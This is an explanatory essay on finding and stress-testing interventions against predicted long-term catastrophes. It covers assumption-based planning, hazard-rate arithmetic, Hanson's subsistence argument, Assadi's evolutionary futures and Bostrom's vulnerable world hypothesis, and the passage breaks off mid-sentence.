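# How to find policies and technologies that prevent a predicted bad outcome, and test them when the assumptions change

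## Predictions that hold only under certain assumptions

Macrostrategy is the study of how people's present actions may affect humanity's long-term future. This definition comes from *Macrostrategy*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The entry credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with pioneering the field. In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which has since closed. It brought together philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists to work on large questions that academic funders tended to avoid (Sandberg, 2024, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*). In his talk *Macrostrategy*, Bostrom (2016) said that such research has to deal with, among other things, existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term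 potential) and the limits on how far ahead anyone can foresee the effects of an act.

The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2026), in *Macrostrategy research*, guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy work relevant to AI, and notes that they have not settled on a name for it. It gives two reasons for caution about their conclusions. Many of the technologies and political situations they theorise about do not exist yet, so the theories are hard to check. The research is also usually several steps away from a policy that someone could adopt.

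Much of what the field produces takes the form of a conditional prediction, a claim that an outcome is likely if a stated set of assumptions holds. Bostrom's idea of a "vulnerable world" is a good specimen. In the summary on the Future of Humanity Institute's website, such a world has some level of technology at which civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation, unless it has first left the "semi-anarchic default condition". By that phrase Bostrom means, roughly, a world with weak preventive policing, weak global governance and people with many different motives. A reader can accept every word of this and still think devastation unlikely, because she expects governance to improve in time. Her reasoning is easier to see with the prediction written as one part of a sum, where A stands for the assumptions:

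P(outcome) = P(outcome | A) × P(A) + P(outcome | not A) × P(not A)

A conditional prediction gives only the first term on the right. To make a decision, someone also has to estimate how likely the assumptions are and what happens if they are false.

An intervention is a policy or technology meant to make a predicted outcome less likely, less severe or easier to recover from. To find a good one, researchers first identify the prediction's load-bearing assumptions, which are those whose failure would overturn the prediction or the case for the intervention. They then derive candidate interventions and estimate their effects in a model. To test the results, they run the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions, change its structure, let rivals respond, and have people work through written scenarios and exercises. They still have to choose a plan when the tests give conflicting results,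 and that plan should change if an assumption fails.

### Deep uncertainty and four kinds of assumption

Insurers can use decades of claims to price fire cover, but nobody has a comparable record for events that would end or permanently damage civilisation. Missing data is only part of the problem. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction by the American research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the system, the probabilities to put into it, or the value to place on the possible results.

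RAND looks for policies that do acceptably well across a wide range of futures, and adjusts them as information comes in. It contrasts this with "predict-then-act", in which analysts forecast the future and then pick the best policy for that forecast. Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that prediction-based advice can undermine trust and hinder good decisions under deep uncertainty. RAND researchers built much of this toolkit, so they may oversell it. Analysts who give up on a single best forecast also still need some probabilities, since a choice can depend on whether an assumption is 5% or 50% likely.

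An invented case helps to sort the assumptions. Suppose researchers predict that if viruses keep passing from wild animals to people at a rising rate, a severe pandemic is likely within fifty years. Someone then proposes an international programme to collect animal viruses, study in laboratories which of them could infect people, and prepare vaccines in advance. The prediction and the proposal rest on assumptions of four kinds:

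- Numbers, such as how many viruses jump to people each year and what share of those spread easily from person to person.
- Model structure, meaning which causes exist and how they connect. The prediction treats wild animals as the only source of pandemics. A model that also contains laboratory accidents has a different structure, and adjusting the rate of animal infections will not turn one model into the other.
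- The behaviour of others. The programme's planners may assume that no rival government sets up a careless copy of it, and that nobody uses its published findings to build a weapon.
- Values, such as how much worse it is to lose all future generations than to lose a tenth of the people alive now, or how much present cost a given cut in future risk can justify.

RAND's three-part definition covers models, probabilities and values, but behaviour should be listed separately because people react to the intervention. Unlike a virus, a company or a rival state may change its plans in response to a government ban. The Channel Tunnel is an example of what happens when analysts leave such reactions out. Most forecasts of its passenger traffic ignored competition from low-cost airlines and the ferry operators' price responses, and twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still had not reached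 the predicted numbers. An analyst can model a rival's behaviour as a number, such as a 30% chance that the rival breaks an agreement. But if that number stays at 30% however the intervention changes the rival's incentives, the model leaves out the reaction.

Values also differ from the other assumptions because further modelling can't settle disagreements about them. Evidence can in principle show that a rate was wrong or that a cause was missing, but two people who agree on every forecast can still rank two interventions in opposite orders because they care about different things.

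Some public bodies already examine policies in this way, on shorter timescales. The European Environment Agency's *future proofing the transition to sustainability* describes a check of the assumptions behind European strategies on the circular economy, air quality, the bioeconomy and transport. The check identified possible measures to make those strategies more robust.

### Three ways to make a bad outcome less bad

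An intervention can lower the probability of the outcome, reduce its severity, or make recovery possible afterwards. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020) call these three layers of defence prevention, response and resilience. In the pandemic case, keeping people away from infected wildlife would be prevention. Producing vaccines fast enough to contain an outbreak before it spread worldwide would be response. A self-sufficient refuge whose occupants could rebuild would be resilience. They admit that the boundaries between the layers blur and that one measure can help at several stages.

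Their framework comes with a small piece of arithmetic. To cause extinction, a danger has to get through all three layers, so

p = c × g × e

where c is the probability that the danger causes a catastrophe at all in some period, g is the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe then ends in extinction. Say c is 20%, g is 50% and e is 10%. Then p is 1%. Halving c takes ten percentage points off it and halving e takes off only five, yet either change brings p down to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors conclude that planners should ask which factor they can halve most often, rather than which they can cut by the most points. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 and very hard to move, since an impact of that size is global at once. Money does more good on deflecting the asteroid beforehand and on securing food supplies for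 afterwards. Where all three layers have a decent chance of working, diminishing returns favour spending on all of them, provided the budget is large enough.

The equivalence between the layers assumes that only extinction counts. With the same numbers, the chance of a global catastrophe (c × g) is 10%. Halving c lowers it to 5%, but halving e leaves it at 10%, so someone who also minds billions of deaths short of extinction should prefer prevention.

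The formula also treats each factor separately, but real measures can affect several at once. In an example from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, traffic restrictions during a pandemic might slow the spread but also slow research on a treatment that would have made the disease survivable.

### Danger that adds up over time

Those probabilities refer to a fixed period, but many long-term predictions concern a danger that persists for as long as some condition lasts. For these predictions, researchers use the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. According to IEEE's *Hazard Function*, the idea began in actuarial work on human mortality, and reliability engineers adopted it in the mid-twentieth century to describe how long components last.

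Write h for the hazard rate and S for the probability of having survived so far. Over a short interval dt, survival falls by the fraction h·dt, so dS = −h·S·dt, which is the same as saying that the logarithm of S falls at the rate h. Adding up over the whole period gives the relation that Breheny, in *Survival Data Analysis*, sets out for his students: S = e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, or the hazard added up over time. The probability that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period is therefore

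P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a P of about 11%. P is slightly lower than H because if a catastrophe happens in March, the first catastrophe can no longer happen in April. Over ten years the gap is large, with H at 1.2 and P at about 70%. H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. *The cumulative hazard*, a set of statistics notes, interprets H as the average number of times the event would happen if it could recur.

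The formula is useful for judging interventions because it accounts for how long the danger lasts. A policy that cuts the hazard from 1% a month to 0.5% but lengthens the dangerous period from one year to two leaves H unchanged at 0.12.

It also shows what goes wrong when analysts average conflicting assumptions too early. Suppose one expert puts the hazard at 2% a month, another thinks the danger is imaginary and puts it at zero, and an analyst finds them equally believable. If she averages the two rates, she gets 1% a month, which implies a 70% chance of catastrophe within ten years. But the first expert's rate implies a 91% chance and the second's implies none, so the right average is about 45%. The blended rate describes a situation that neither expert believes in. It is better to work out the result under each set of assumptions and then combine the results.

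### Testing an intervention outside the assumptions that suggested it

We can apply the same method to the virus-collecting programme, using made-up numbers. Under assumptions A, many dangerous viruses come from wild animals, and the programme lowers the chance of a severe pandemic from 60% to 20%. Under assumptions B, animal viruses rarely cause severe pandemics, and the programme raises the chance from 5% to 10% because it brings dangerous viruses into laboratories, from which they can escape.

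Let q be someone's credence in A, that is, her degree of belief expressed as a probability, and suppose that A and B are the only possibilities. Her total risk is

without the programme: 0.60q + 0.05(1 − q)

with the programme: 0.20q + 0.10(1 − q)

The programme lowers total risk when 0.40q is greater than 0.05(1 − q), which works out to q > 1/9, or about 11%.

| Credence in A | Risk without the programme | Risk with the programme |
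| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 7.8% | 10.5% |
| 1/9 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 54.5% | 19.0% |

Two experts who put the probability of A at 15% and 90% should both support the programme if they accept the other numbers. They only need to agree that A is more likely than one in nine, which is easier than agreeing on how likely it is.

But the threshold depends on what happens under B: it is d/(b + d), where b is the reduction in risk under A and d is the increase under B. If the programme would raise the risk under B from 5% to 25%, d is 20 percentage points and the threshold rises from 1/9 to 1/3. With the original risks, the threshold would also be 1/3 if a pandemic under B would be four times as bad as one under A and the aim is to minimise expected harm. In either case, the expert who gives A a 15% probability should now oppose the programme.

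An analyst who had worked only within A would have missed all of this. She would have seen the risk fall by two thirds, and she could have spent years refining that estimate without learning much that mattered to the decision. If better modelling under A cut the benefit from 40 points to 30, the threshold would move only from 1/9 to 1/7. People also proposed the programme because it looked good under A, so another favourable result under A is mostly to be expected and gives little help in deciding whether to go ahead.

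Real cases usually involve more than two sets of assumptions, and nobody can be sure of having listed them all. If the programme would do serious harm under a third set, a credence in A well above 1/9 may not be enough to justify it.

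## Finding the assumptions that a predicted outcome depends on

Published predictions seldom come with their assumptions already sorted into A and B, as they were in the virus example. Someone who wants to prevent the outcome first has to rewrite the prediction as an argument, with a list of premises and a conclusion that follows if they are all true. They then negate the premises one at a time and check whether the conclusion still follows.

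A predicted outcome can still happen when the argument for it fails. For example, a laboratory accident could cause a pandemic even if wild animals stopped infecting people. So someone who negates a premise also has to ask how likely the outcome is without it. The prediction depends on the premise only if negating it makes the outcome much less likely.

### Load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions

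RAND researchers developed a version of this test for the US Army, which wanted to plan its doctrine up to thirty years ahead. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) count an assumption as important if negating it would significantly change an organisation's plans. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations' forces, and it had spent heavily on preparing to do so. Oddly, this assumption was not important by their definition, because the plans would stay the same if the Army fought alone. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the whole concept depended on them.

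Dewar and his co-authors separately judge whether an assumption is vulnerable, meaning that some plausible event would break it within the planning horizon, the furthest date that the plan considers. Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaces "important" with "load-bearing". For example, any dinner for two depends on the other person being available, so that assumption is load-bearing. It is very vulnerable on a first date but fairly safe on a spouse's birthday. The assumptions most likely to cause nasty surprises are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

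The researchers found 23 assumptions in the Army's case, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Looking back at a sample of nine, they judged that only the implicit ones were arguably important. This is one case and relies on their own judgement, but it suggests that listing the assumptions a document states is a poor way to find the ones that matter.

The evidence that the method prevents surprises is mostly anecdotal. Dewar describes a manufacturing company whose plans appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. His team pointed this out in late 2000, and the market fell before the company had fully worked through the alternatives. He concedes that nobody can directly count the surprises a planning method has prevented.

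A planner who applies the test usually wants her assumptions to hold, whereas someone who applies it to a long-run prediction of disaster wants an assumption to fail. Much of prevention consists of causing such failures. The 1993 report defines a "shaping action" broadly enough to cover both aims, as one that either averts or causes the failure of a vulnerable assumption.

The other change concerns the time horizon. Dewar and colleagues point out that without one, every assumption is vulnerable. Nearly any assumption could fail over millions of years, so vulnerability no longer shows which ones deserve attention. More useful questions are whether people can make an assumption fail and whether the failure would last.

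### Hanson's argument for a future near subsistence

The economist Robin Hanson has argued that in the long run most people will probably live near subsistence, with little more than they need to survive and reproduce. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, summarises the reasoning. If a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth, growth in income per head must eventually stop, and population growth might then bring income down to subsistence. The prosperity of the industrial era would turn out to be a brief interlude. Written as premises, the argument looks roughly like this:

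1. Total wealth cannot keep growing as fast as population can.
2. Some people will keep having more children, or making more copies of themselves, whenever they can support them, and their descendants will inherit the tendency.
3. Nobody will stop them.
4. No recurring disaster will hold numbers well below what the resources can support.

Therefore the median person will end up near subsistence.

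The predicted outcome follows from any steady, positive rate of population growth. If total wealth is fixed and population grows at a rate n, income per head falls in proportion to e^(−nt). Falling from 100 times subsistence to subsistence takes ln(100)/n years, which is about 460 years at 1% a year and 4,600 years at 0.1%. A lower rate only postpones the outcome, so preventing it requires population growth to stop. Settling space also only postpones it, because the volume that travellers can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population growing by a steady percentage eventually grows faster than that.

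Low birth rates in rich countries don't refute premise 2, because it requires only that some people keep multiplying. Hanson discusses fertility decline in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025). If one person in a thousand belongs to a group that grows by 2% a year, that group will match today's entire population in about 350 years. But the premise also requires that enough children stay in the group. A group growing at 2% a year grows by about 64% in a 25-year generation, so if 40% of each generation leaves and adopts ordinary family sizes, the group stops growing. Hanson's defenders can answer that groups which keep their children will then outgrow groups which lose them. Either way, an analyst can learn more about premise 2 from the rate at which children leave than from the average birth rate.

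Hanson also reaches the same conclusion without relying on human births. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he described a future with cheap emulations, which are working computer copies of human minds. Factories could make them as fast as anyone wanted, and there would be so many that wages would fall to near subsistence. So premise 2 could hold even if every human family stayed small.

### Six ways the prediction could fail

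Wei Dai, a writer on the forum LessWrong, answered Hanson with *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a list of ways humanity might avoid this future. (Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to grow faster than the food supply.) Five of the six entries each negate one of the premises above.

"Unlimited growth" negates premise 1 by supposing that physics, or the nature of value, leaves room for the economy to grow forever. Hanson replied in the comments that he could not rule this out, but that the best current physics allows an estimate of the limits. Premise 1 would also have to fail by more than it first appears. When a commenter suggested sending surplus people into newly created universes, another pointed out that moving 10^70 creatures into a universe is a separate problem from creating it.

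"Selfish memes" negates premise 2. Ideas that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading those ideas rather than raising children might continue to prevail over genes. Hanson objected that having children may be a good way to spread ideas.

Two entries negate premise 3. Under a "singleton", a world government or superpower imposes population control everywhere. With "strong security", good defences let each nation or community limit its own numbers and keep invaders and immigrants out.

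Premise 4 fails if disease, war or natural disaster regularly cuts the population back. The conclusion then no longer follows, but hardly anyone would want this to happen. As one commenter noted, much of the population would still die before reproducing. Some ways of making a premise false are therefore not worth recommending as policies.

Dai's point about "non-human capital" does not fit any of the four premises. Dai suggests that a nation which spends too much on raising people and too little on building machines will lose wealth and power to its rivals, so competition would punish population growth. If this is possible, the argument has a fifth premise, missing from the list above, that a growing population does not weaken a group against its competitors. Hanson answered that Dai should learn more growth theory. When Dai asked what was wrong with the idea, another commenter guessed that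 owners of capital would spend the proceeds on reproducing. That answer relies on premise 2 again, and it does not explain how such owners would keep their capital when competing with rivals who reinvested the proceeds.

### Three conditions that could stop competitive pressure

Subsistence is one possible result of unrestrained competition. Assadi, of the Center for the Governance of AI, describes a wider class of "evolutionary futures", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. These futures are not bad by definition. His historical example is the spread of agriculture. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. A hypothetical example is a population of digital minds that gradually lose whatever doesn't help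 them work. In an extreme version that Assadi takes from Nick Bostrom, they lose consciousness.

Many countries today keep costly rules for decades without rivals overrunning them, which seems to be evidence against this claim. Assadi gives two reasons not to rely on that evidence. People are currently far richer than subsistence, which leaves slack, and technology changes so fast that selection has little time to favour the institutions best suited to any one stage. Both protections would weaken if growth and invention slowed down.

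He names three conditions that could stop the pressure, and each points to a class of intervention.

A world government could ban practices that nobody wants but that give an advantage to whoever adopts them. Interventions that move in this direction give international bodies the power to enforce their decisions. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country it finds is building a bomb, but it has no army to enforce its decisions.

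Strong multilateral coordination would let states or other groups restrain one another without a ruler. The fishers of Alanya in Turkey did this in the 1970s by drawing lots for fishing spots, moving along one spot each day and policing the system themselves. Bargaining is harder when the parties cannot check each other's claims or bind themselves to keep a promise, so interventions here try to solve these two problems. Jon Hovi and his collaborators proposed that countries in environmental treaties deposit large sums in advance as security for their compliance. Technology may also help parties check each other's claims, but it can help them cheat too. The winner of a 2015 programming contest wrote innocent-looking arms-inspection software that would accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead.

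A community with a strong defensive advantage could ignore its competitors. Some hunter-gatherers in the Andaman Islands had this advantage as long as no farming people could reach them by ship. The corresponding interventions are technologies that make defence easier relative to attack.

Assadi thinks it hard to see how anyone could avoid an evolutionary future if all three conditions were absent. For someone who accepts that, the probability has a lower bound:

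P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no G) × P(no C | no G) × P(no D | no G and no C)

where G is a world government, C is strong coordination and D is a strong defensive advantage. If each factor is 50%, the bound is 12.5%. To get it below 1% with equal factors, someone would have to give each condition about a 79% chance of arising after the earlier ones had failed. (All of this supposes that humanity neither goes extinct nor loses power to uncontrolled AI first.) The bound is only as good as the claim that no fourth escape exists, and Assadi supports that claim by the difficulty of imagining one.

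### Whether one condition is enough

The formula gives a lower bound because a condition can hold without preventing the outcome. For example, a world government could let competition continue, or it could collapse. Assadi notes that even one that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that the Earth can still support life. A world government could also become a tyranny, which could be very stable because it would have no outside rivals to fall behind. Assadi suggests that coordination may be the more promising aim.

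Coordination alone can prevent the predicted subsistence incomes only if nearly everyone takes part, because a group that stays outside the agreement can multiply and then take land from those who kept to it. Strong defences stop such a group from taking land, but Hanson told Dai that they might keep incomes high inside the nations that limit their numbers without keeping the world median high.

In an invented example, ten nations have equal, fixed resources and perfect defences, and nobody migrates. A nation that does not limit its population grows to 1,000 people living at subsistence, while one that keeps its population at 20 has 50 times as much per person.

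| Nations that limit their population | World population | Average income (subsistence = 1) | Median income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9,020 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5,100 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1,180 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 200 | 50 | 50 |

Even if nine out of ten nations limit their populations, most people live in the tenth. A reply in the same thread proposed combining strong security with something that leads a large majority of nations to adopt population controls. With these numbers, the nations with controls would have to hold more than 98% of the resources for most people to live in them. If people in those nations lived at twice subsistence, more than two thirds would be enough.

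The table also shows that an intervention can prevent one predicted outcome but not another that sounds much the same. Dai wrote about the average standard of living, while Hanson said that his claims were mostly about the median, because theory makes clearer predictions about it. With nine limiting nations, the average is eight and a half times subsistence, but the median is unchanged. By Assadi's standard, those nine nations have escaped competitive pressure and chosen their own way of life.

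An assumption behind the prediction may also make any of the three conditions hard to bring about. Assadi observes that the worry about competition is strongest if decision-makers have little power to shape history. In that case, their attempts to create a world government or a lasting treaty will probably fail too. An analyst who raises her estimate of the danger because she thinks decision-makers have little power should therefore also lower her estimate of how well these interventions would work.

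### Premises that fail together

Negating assumptions one at a time works badly when a single cause could make several of them fail, because a plan might still work if any one of them failed but not if they all did. Dewar and colleagues give the break-up of the Soviet Union as an example. Signs of it in 1985 would have weakened American assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases, containment and the future of NATO all at once.

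Shared causes also change the probabilities. Suppose that future technology is equally likely to make monitoring easy or hard. Easy monitoring would help a world government enforce its laws, treaty partners catch cheats and defenders see an attack coming. Say that each of Assadi's three conditions has an 80% chance of arising if monitoring is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. Each condition then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the three chances of failure as if they were independent gives 12.5%. The actual chance that all three fail is the average of 0.2³ and 0.8³, which is 26%. Assadi's formula allows for this because it uses the probability of each failure given that the earlier conditions have failed. Here those probabilities are 50%, 68% and 76%, since each failure is evidence that monitoring is hard.

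The opposite mistake is to dismiss two premises that matter because either one is enough to support the conclusion. If human births and emulated minds could each fill the world on their own, removing only one of them would not change Hanson's conclusion. An analyst who tested them separately would decide that the prediction depended on neither, though removing both would overturn it.

Some researchers draw the connections between premises as a map. The report *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes an attempt to map the debate about catastrophic risk from advanced AI, building on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. Each disputed hypothesis is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that information about the first should change the estimate of the second. For example, whether advanced AI will pursue its own goals affects whether it will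 try to modify itself or design successors. That affects how suddenly its abilities might grow, and therefore the chance of catastrophe. Other nodes represent lines of safety research and are placed next to the hypotheses they might affect. Readers can see on the map when several premises depend on the same hypothesis, which is hard to see in a numbered list.

The project's software can also take probabilities for the nodes, so readers could substitute their own numbers and see how the result changes. Building such a model takes a lot of work. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, which describes a later effort to automate such maps, notes that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith spent months building a model of AI catastrophe by hand, which the MTAIR team then included in its demonstration.

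The arrows in the MTAIR map show what counts as evidence, which is not always a cause. An analyst looking for interventions therefore has to check which arrows are causal. A falling barometer is good evidence of a storm, but holding its needle still would not prevent the storm. Similarly, analogies with human evolution may change someone's estimate of how AI will develop, but no policy can act on them. The map also has no loops, so it cannot directly show a government responding to a rising risk and reducing it. To model that response, the analyst has to add separate nodes for earlier and later dates.

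### Premises that nobody has stated or imagined

People leave some assumptions off the list because they seem too obvious to mention. Hanson's argument, for example, relies on an assumption about who counts as a person. Commenters on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* suggested that specialised machines without feelings might do most of the work, or that many bodies might belong to a single mind. The same world could then have a few rich inhabitants or a vast number of poor ones, depending on how one counts, and learning more about the economy would not settle which description is right.

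Other premises go unstated because nobody has thought of the event that would make them false. Assadi asks readers to imagine forecasting in the year 600 whether one state would come to control all of the Middle East and North Africa. A careful analyst would have compared the prospects of the Byzantine and Persian empires and missed the rise of Islam. Dai recommends asking repeatedly whether the list of possible failures is complete, though the person asking has the same blind spots each time.

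Bringing in other people helps more. Dewar suggests showing outsiders the list with a note that it contains all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which tempts readers to add one. For the Army project, the researchers asked 16 colleagues to imagine waking after a thirty-year sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. Each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing what the Army now did. The questions showed which changes the participants thought could matter. One question was whether the United Nations had acquired the military strength to enforce sanctions. All 16 worked at RAND, though, and about half were serving officers, so they probably shared some blind spots too.

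Dewar and colleagues accept that planners can never know they have found every important assumption. An analyst can still allow for missing ones in her estimate. If she thinks that, when all three of Assadi's conditions fail, there is still a 20% chance of avoiding the outcome in some way he did not list, his bound drops from 12.5% to 10%. The 20% is a guess, but leaving it out would assume that no such way exists.

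## Deriving candidate policies and technologies

An analyst who knows which premises a prediction depends on still has to find a policy or technology that would make one of them false. It helps to rewrite the premises as a causal chain of events and look for ways to prevent each one. For an engineered virus to cause a pandemic, for example, someone has to want to cause it, learn how, get the materials and release the virus, which then has to spread and make people seriously ill. Most of the candidates below come from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) and *Differential Technology Development* (Sandberg).

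| Link | Candidate policy | Candidate technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone wants to cause a pandemic | Background checks on staff in some laboratories | None obvious |
| They learn how | Funders consider whether findings would make an attack easier | Safer substitutes for risky research |
| They get the materials | DNA suppliers must check who their customers are | Better screening of the genes that customers order |
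| They release the virus | Channels for whistleblowers | Tracking of key materials and equipment |
| The virus spreads | More public health staff | Outbreak monitoring, better air filters |
| People become seriously ill | Plans for distributing vaccines quickly | Vaccines that work against a whole class of viruses |

Convergence Analysis, an organisation that researches strategies for reducing existential risk, suggests questions for extending such a list. It asks what people already do about the problem and what has worked on similar ones. It then asks what lies between two candidates on the list, what lies beyond them, and what would be totally different. For example, Bostrom's proposal that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order lies between banning DNA synthesis machines and letting anyone buy one. Convergence Analysis also asks how an intervention could backfire, a question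 that would have helped the planners of the virus-collecting programme.

Candidates also affect one another, so Convergence Analysis recommends combining them into packages before modelling their effects. Screening DNA orders does little good if a would-be attacker can buy a benchtop machine and make the DNA himself, so screening belongs in a package with controls on those machines. An analyst who modelled screening alone would overrate it, or would probably discard it if the machines had already spread.

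Each policy also needs someone to carry it out. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, sorts the options in its field into actors, the levers each actor holds, and the pathways by which others can influence those actors. In the DNA case, the suppliers hold the lever because they can refuse an order. A research funder could influence them by paying only for DNA from suppliers that screen.

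### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom applies the same reasoning to technology as a whole. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. He defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

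He also spells out the three features of the semi-anarchic default condition:

- States cannot reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something illegal, even something that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

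He then describes four types of vulnerability, each with a scenario. In "easy nukes" (Type-1), anyone can make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. Nearly everyone would refrain, but Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would not, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

In a "safe first strike" scenario (Type-2a), only a few powerful states can cause the devastation, but each has a strong reason to do so. During the Cold War, submarines could hide from an attack and then retaliate, so striking first was unattractive. If they had been easy to track, both sides would have had reason to strike before the other did.

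In Bostrom's "worse global warming" scenario (Type-2b), a huge number of people each do a little damage because they benefit from it. He imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.

Finally, in "surprising strangelets" (Type-0), a physics experiment destroys the planet by accident. Scientists have made large errors with dangerous technology before. They expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

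### Which remedy answers which vulnerability

Under the hypothesis, devastation follows if technology keeps advancing and the three features persist. Negating each condition gives Bostrom's four possible remedies: restrict technology, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance.

| Vulnerability | Restrict technology | Change motives | Preventive policing | Global governance |
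| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy nukes | Buys time | Little help | Main remedy | Compels states that refuse to police |
| Safe first strike | Buys time | Some help | Little help, and may do harm | Main remedy |
| Worse global warming | Buys time | Little help | Ordinary enforcement is usually enough | Main remedy |
| Surprising strangelets | Helps if it gives time for checks | Little help | Little help | Helps only if it brings more caution |

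Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological development would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. But he favours giving up particular lines of work, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce.

Changing people's motives does little to reduce the risk from easy nukes. Suppose that devastation requires between one and a million willing attackers, and that each factor of ten in that range is equally likely to contain the true number. If 8,000 people are willing, the chance that this is enough is log₁₀(8,000)/6, or 65%. Halving their number to 4,000 lowers the chance only to 60%. This cuts the risk by about 8%, in line with Bostrom's rough estimate of 5% or 10% for halving the apocalyptic residual. Persuasion works better against a safe first strike, because changing the attitudes of two or three governments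 could be enough.

Policing and governance are therefore the general remedies, and some vulnerabilities need both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, every state would have to watch its population closely, and some form of governance would have to compel the states that refused. Policing alone could make a safe first strike more likely. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the same strong powers to tax, conscript and spread propaganda that give a government control at home.

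Accidents fit the scheme least well. As Bostrom defines them, the people in charge would wrongly believe that the benefits outweighed the risks, so they would go ahead even if they were well coordinated, and so would a world government that shared their mistake.

To show what effective policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts human officers to suspicious activity. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output. He also argues that waiting for a clear threat is risky, because a surveillance system would take many years to build and a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction within days of a laboratory result.

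### The risk of lasting tyranny

A government with these powers might abuse them and never give them up. Bostrom accepts much of this objection. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He quotes Julian Sanchez's warning that even a system used scrupulously for years would be hard to dismantle if the wrong people took control of it.

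He replies that the system could require several independent parties to agree before it operates, and could show officials only what they legitimately need. A careful project begun in calm times, he argues, might even lower the risk of tyranny by preventing a frightened government from starting a worse project in a crisis. He adds that the risk might be worth accepting even if it rose overall. He claims to give only one reason in favour of these powers, and leaves the overall verdict open.

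In the discussion of the EA Forum essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok conceded that he had sometimes overstated Bostrom's position. But he argued that a society couldn't safely increase surveillance a little without accepting an extreme and permanent form of it, unless people had a reliable way to take the powers back. He thought this would be extremely difficult.

The dispute depends partly on how bad each outcome is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surveillance would cut the chance of devastation from 80% to 20% if the world is vulnerable, and would add a 5% chance of permanent tyranny whether or not it is. If the two outcomes are equally bad, surveillance is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the probability that the world is vulnerable is above about 8%. But permanent tyranny may be worse, because humanity could recover from some of the events that Bostrom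 counts as devastation. If tyranny is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 83%. Bostrom deliberately included events less severe than extinction, arguing that people would accept a great deal of surveillance to prevent even region-wide destruction. That may be true of surveillance they could later end, but it's much less convincing if the surveillance is permanent.

He also recommends partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, including most of the biotechnology policies in the table at the start of this section. These measures protect against fewer dangers, but they don't require building the tools of a police state.

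### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Differential technological development is a partial measure that changes the timing of technologies and leaves most of the default condition alone. People slow down dangerous technologies relative to protective ones. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. This approach can help even if humanity will eventually develop every possible technology, because a dangerous invention does less harm if the defence already exists. For example, Sandberg says people could have invented vaccines before they began making long sea voyages, which he thinks would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed in the Americas.

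We can use the hazard rate to calculate how much a change in timing reduces the risk. Suppose a dangerous technology creates a 1% chance of catastrophe each month until a defence is ready. If the gap between the two is three years, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, and if it is two years, the chance is 21%. Delaying the dangerous technology by a year has the same effect as having the defence ready a year earlier, as long as changing one date doesn't change the other. If both technologies depend on the same basic science, slowing that science may delay both and leave the gap unchanged.

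Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, name three classes of technology that reduce risk. Sandberg, one of the co-authors, illustrates them in his own chapter:

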